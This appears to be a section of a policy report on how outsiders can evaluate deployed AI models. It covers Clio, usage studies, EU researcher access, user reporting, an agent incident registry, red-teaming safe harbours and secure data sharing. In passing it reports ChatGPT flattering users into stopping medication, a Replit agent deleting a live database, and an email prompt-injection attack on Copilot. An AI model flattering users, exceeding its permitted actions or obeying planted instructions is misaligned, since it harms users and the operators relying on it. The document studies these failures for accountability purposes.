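Developers also publish statistics on how people use their models. Anthropic's usage studies rely on a tool called Clio, which summarises large numbers of conversations without requiring staff to read them. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe it as a system that sorts a fixed batch of transcripts into groups and has Claude label them. A 2024 paper by Tamkin and colleagues, who built Clio, explains the steps:

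1. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, such as "summarising an applicant's payslips", with instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers, and puts those closest together in the same group.
3. Claude gives each group a title and a summary.
4. The tool discards groups with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for private information.
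5. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse.

This works well for discovering unexpected uses, but poorly for finding wrong answers that look right. The 500 agencies' million payslip summaries would probably form one large group. The 100 conversations with a wrong income figure would have almost the same descriptions as the rest, so they would not stand out. Asking a different question in the first step, such as whether the user complained, could reveal some failures, but not those that nobody noticed.

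Outsiders can't check the selection either, because only the developer holds the full set of conversations. The developer also chooses the products, dates, questions and minimum group size. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. The test is useful evidence of how well Clio sorts conversations, but it can't show whether a particular study started from a representative sample.

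OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations so that no researcher had to read them. The study excluded business customers, people under 18, users who had opted out of training, and conversations that users had deleted. These exclusions were reasonable for protecting privacy, but they mean that the best-known public account of ChatGPT's use contains no information about its performance under commercial contracts. The sample may also underrepresent answers that upset users, who may be more likely to delete those conversations.

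### The EU's right of access for researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to companies' internal data. This right applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", a designation that requires an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a researcher proposes a project and specifies the data it needs. The project must study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights or public health, or the company's efforts to reduce them. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the result, discloses the project's funding and can keep the data safe. If the researcher qualifies, the regulator sends the company a formal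 request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its service's security or its confidential information, including trade secrets. If it does, it must propose another way to provide what the researcher needs. Researchers must make their results public for free.

This procedure gives outsiders much more control than the evaluators' agreements do, because the researcher chooses the question and a regulator decides whether the request is justified. The detailed rules have applied only since October 2025. A simpler part of Article 40 covers data that is publicly accessible on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

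The right covers some AI chatbots, but mostly because they are built into designated platforms. X is a designated platform, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into risks from Grok, its built-in chatbot. A researcher could therefore argue for access to data on Grok's effects on X. ChatGPT is a harder case because a company's duties begin only after designation. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold, but in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. Even if it did, designating the search feature might not cover other uses of ChatGPT.

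The law would not cover the payslip tool, no matter how many agencies bought it, because the tool is neither a public platform nor a search engine. The same is true of a model that an integrator rents through an API.

### Reports and conversations from users

People who encounter a failure can describe it without the developer's permission, unless a contract forbids it. Dai and colleagues propose a system called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their bad experiences, an administrator looks for patterns across the reports, and enough similar reports lead to action. The researchers know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

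Dai and colleagues' main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The updated model encouraged some users to stop taking medication. OpenAI's tests had not identified the problem, but so many people posted examples online that the company withdrew the update about a week after the complaints began. Dai and colleagues point out that the problem came to light partly by luck, because the flattery affected almost everyone and made funny posts. An error such as misreading a payslip affects few people and is unlikely to attract the same attention online.

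Pooling reports can reveal who is at risk as well as whether a problem exists. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Analysis of the US vaccine-reporting system later showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. The US consumer finance regulator also collects complaints in a database, but it passes each one to the company concerned, which must respond. Academics later found problematic trends across the complaints.

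Who runs a reporting system affects the data and what can be done with it. A developer can match reports to model updates and fix the fault, but it can ignore them. A customer, such as a hospital that collects doctors' reports on an AI note-taking tool, can change how its staff use the product and press the vendor to fix it. An independent organisation can publish whatever patterns it finds, but usually has almost no information beyond the reports.

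Independent groups have successfully pooled user data to study other algorithms. Mozilla used a browser extension, RegretsReporter, to collect data from YouTube users about videos they regretted seeing. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. FairFare collected ride-hailing drivers' pay records, and its statistics influenced legislation. Drivers could contribute because they knew what they had earned. A housing applicant can't report an AI error without knowing that a model supplied the income figure, so pooling applicants' reports depends on rules that require agencies to tell them a model was used.

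Researchers can also ask people to donate whole conversations. For the WildChat dataset, Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT through their own website and collected about a million conversations from users who agreed to share them. Other researchers can study the full text, which no developer's usage study allows. But people willing to use a free research site may differ from ChatGPT's ordinary users, so an error rate calculated from donated conversations applies only to the users who donated them. Some conversations also can't be donated, such as a caseworker's conversation that contains an applicant's payslip.

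### The Agent Incident Registry

Public registries collect failures that someone has already disclosed. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) assembled 487 records of events involving AI agents, disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. They found 602 candidates in 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and news reports, then merged 115 duplicates.

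The curators required each record to have a source they could retrieve and an exact quotation from it. They left another 52 leads without such support out of the statistics. A quotation proves only that a source made a claim. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked every record. The second person could see the first one's labels, so the check can catch mistakes but doesn't measure whether two people would independently agree.

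The registry separates actual harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. It counts the reported deletion of a company's live database by a coding agent on the Replit platform as actual harm. It counts an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot as a demonstration, because researchers showed that it worked but no customer is known to have been harmed.

| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm |
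|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve actual harm, but this share does not measure the chance that an agent's failure will hurt someone. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the share would drop to 27% without any agent becoming safer. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, the share is 24%. Excluding the website that contributed the most records raises that share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

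Like the public reports on medical devices and car crashes, the registry has no count of uses, so no one can calculate a failure rate from it. The 92 failures without an attacker would mean a rate of one in 100,000 if they came from 9.2 million runs, and one in 100 million if they came from 9.2 billion. Many failures also never become public, and companies that disclose their flaws diligently appear more often. Kumar and colleagues state these limits and disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how the registry presents the risks.

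A better use is to find gaps in tests. InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 agent tests, contains only cases in which an attacker plants instructions. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database unprompted. Several agents in the registry did something similar without any attacker. For most records, however, the public sources don't show whether a safeguard worked. That information is usually in the developer's or deployer's logs.

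### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

Researchers who can't get existing records can produce new data by testing a model, but standard terms often forbid the tests that matter most for safety. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers offer two kinds of protection. A legal safe harbour would rule out lawsuits against testers who follow rules on privacy and disclosure, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers in advance, and anyone who lost an account could appeal.

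Account protection matters because a researcher who sends thousands of hostile prompts looks much like an attacker, and automated systems may suspend the account long before a lawyer reviews the case.

OpenAI and Anthropic promise in their disclosure policies not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith and follow the rules. These promises most clearly cover conventional flaws, such as one that exposes another customer's account. OpenAI extended its promise to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, but Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this protected. Anthropic has also paid testers to find ways around its safeguards, but this arrangement protects only the people it invites. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws,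 published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt.

A developer's promise doesn't bind an integrator or a cloud host, so someone testing the payslip tool might need permission from all three. A safe harbour also doesn't give researchers access to existing logs. It lets them show that invented payslips can trigger the error and estimate how often they do, but they can't use those tests to work out how many real applicants the error has affected.

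### Sharing records without releasing them

Raw logs contain customers' secrets and personal details, and someone can sometimes work out whom a payslip describes even after names are removed. Each additional organisation with access also gives thieves another target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security.

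There are good reasons not to publish raw logs, but access can vary with the need. The public could get error counts and the number of uses. Vetted researchers could get records stripped of personal details, and a few investigators could see full transcripts when less detailed data wouldn't explain a failure.

Those transcripts don't have to leave the developer's control. In a secure data room, researchers work on computers belonging to the company or a trusted third party. They can't copy the records, and they can take away only results that someone has checked for private information. The lawyers who examined ChatGPT's logs for The New York Times worked under similar restrictions. OpenAI's embedded assessors also work on site.

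A researcher may not need to see individual records. Instead, the researcher can submit a program that runs where the data is stored and receive only totals. Chatterji and colleagues used this method to study how ChatGPT use varied with people's jobs. They could combine employment data with ChatGPT records for about 130,000 users only through approved queries, which returned results for groups of at least 100 people.

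Minimum group sizes protect privacy but can hide rare failures. In the payslip example, about 91 of the 500 agencies would see at least one error in a given month. A rule that suppressed results from fewer than 25 agencies would allow researchers to see that total. But if the errors were spread evenly over five payslip formats, only about 20 agencies would see an error in each format, so the rule would hide all five results. Researchers could combine several months of data or have a trusted official examine the small groups.

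Neither method stops a company from leaving records out before the researcher arrives. To address this, the company could deposit a digital fingerprint of its complete log with a third party each month. The researcher would then choose records at random, and any later deletion or change would cause a mismatch with the fingerprint. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal uses the company never logged, but an auditor could check for those by comparing the number of records with the number of requests on customers' bills.

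Contracts would still have to permit the research. OpenAI's services agreement lets the company use customer content only for listed purposes, which do not include outside research. The 500 agencies could agree to approved queries when they buy the tool. Alternatively, they could each run the same query on their own records and send a neutral body only the number of summaries they checked and the number that were wrong.
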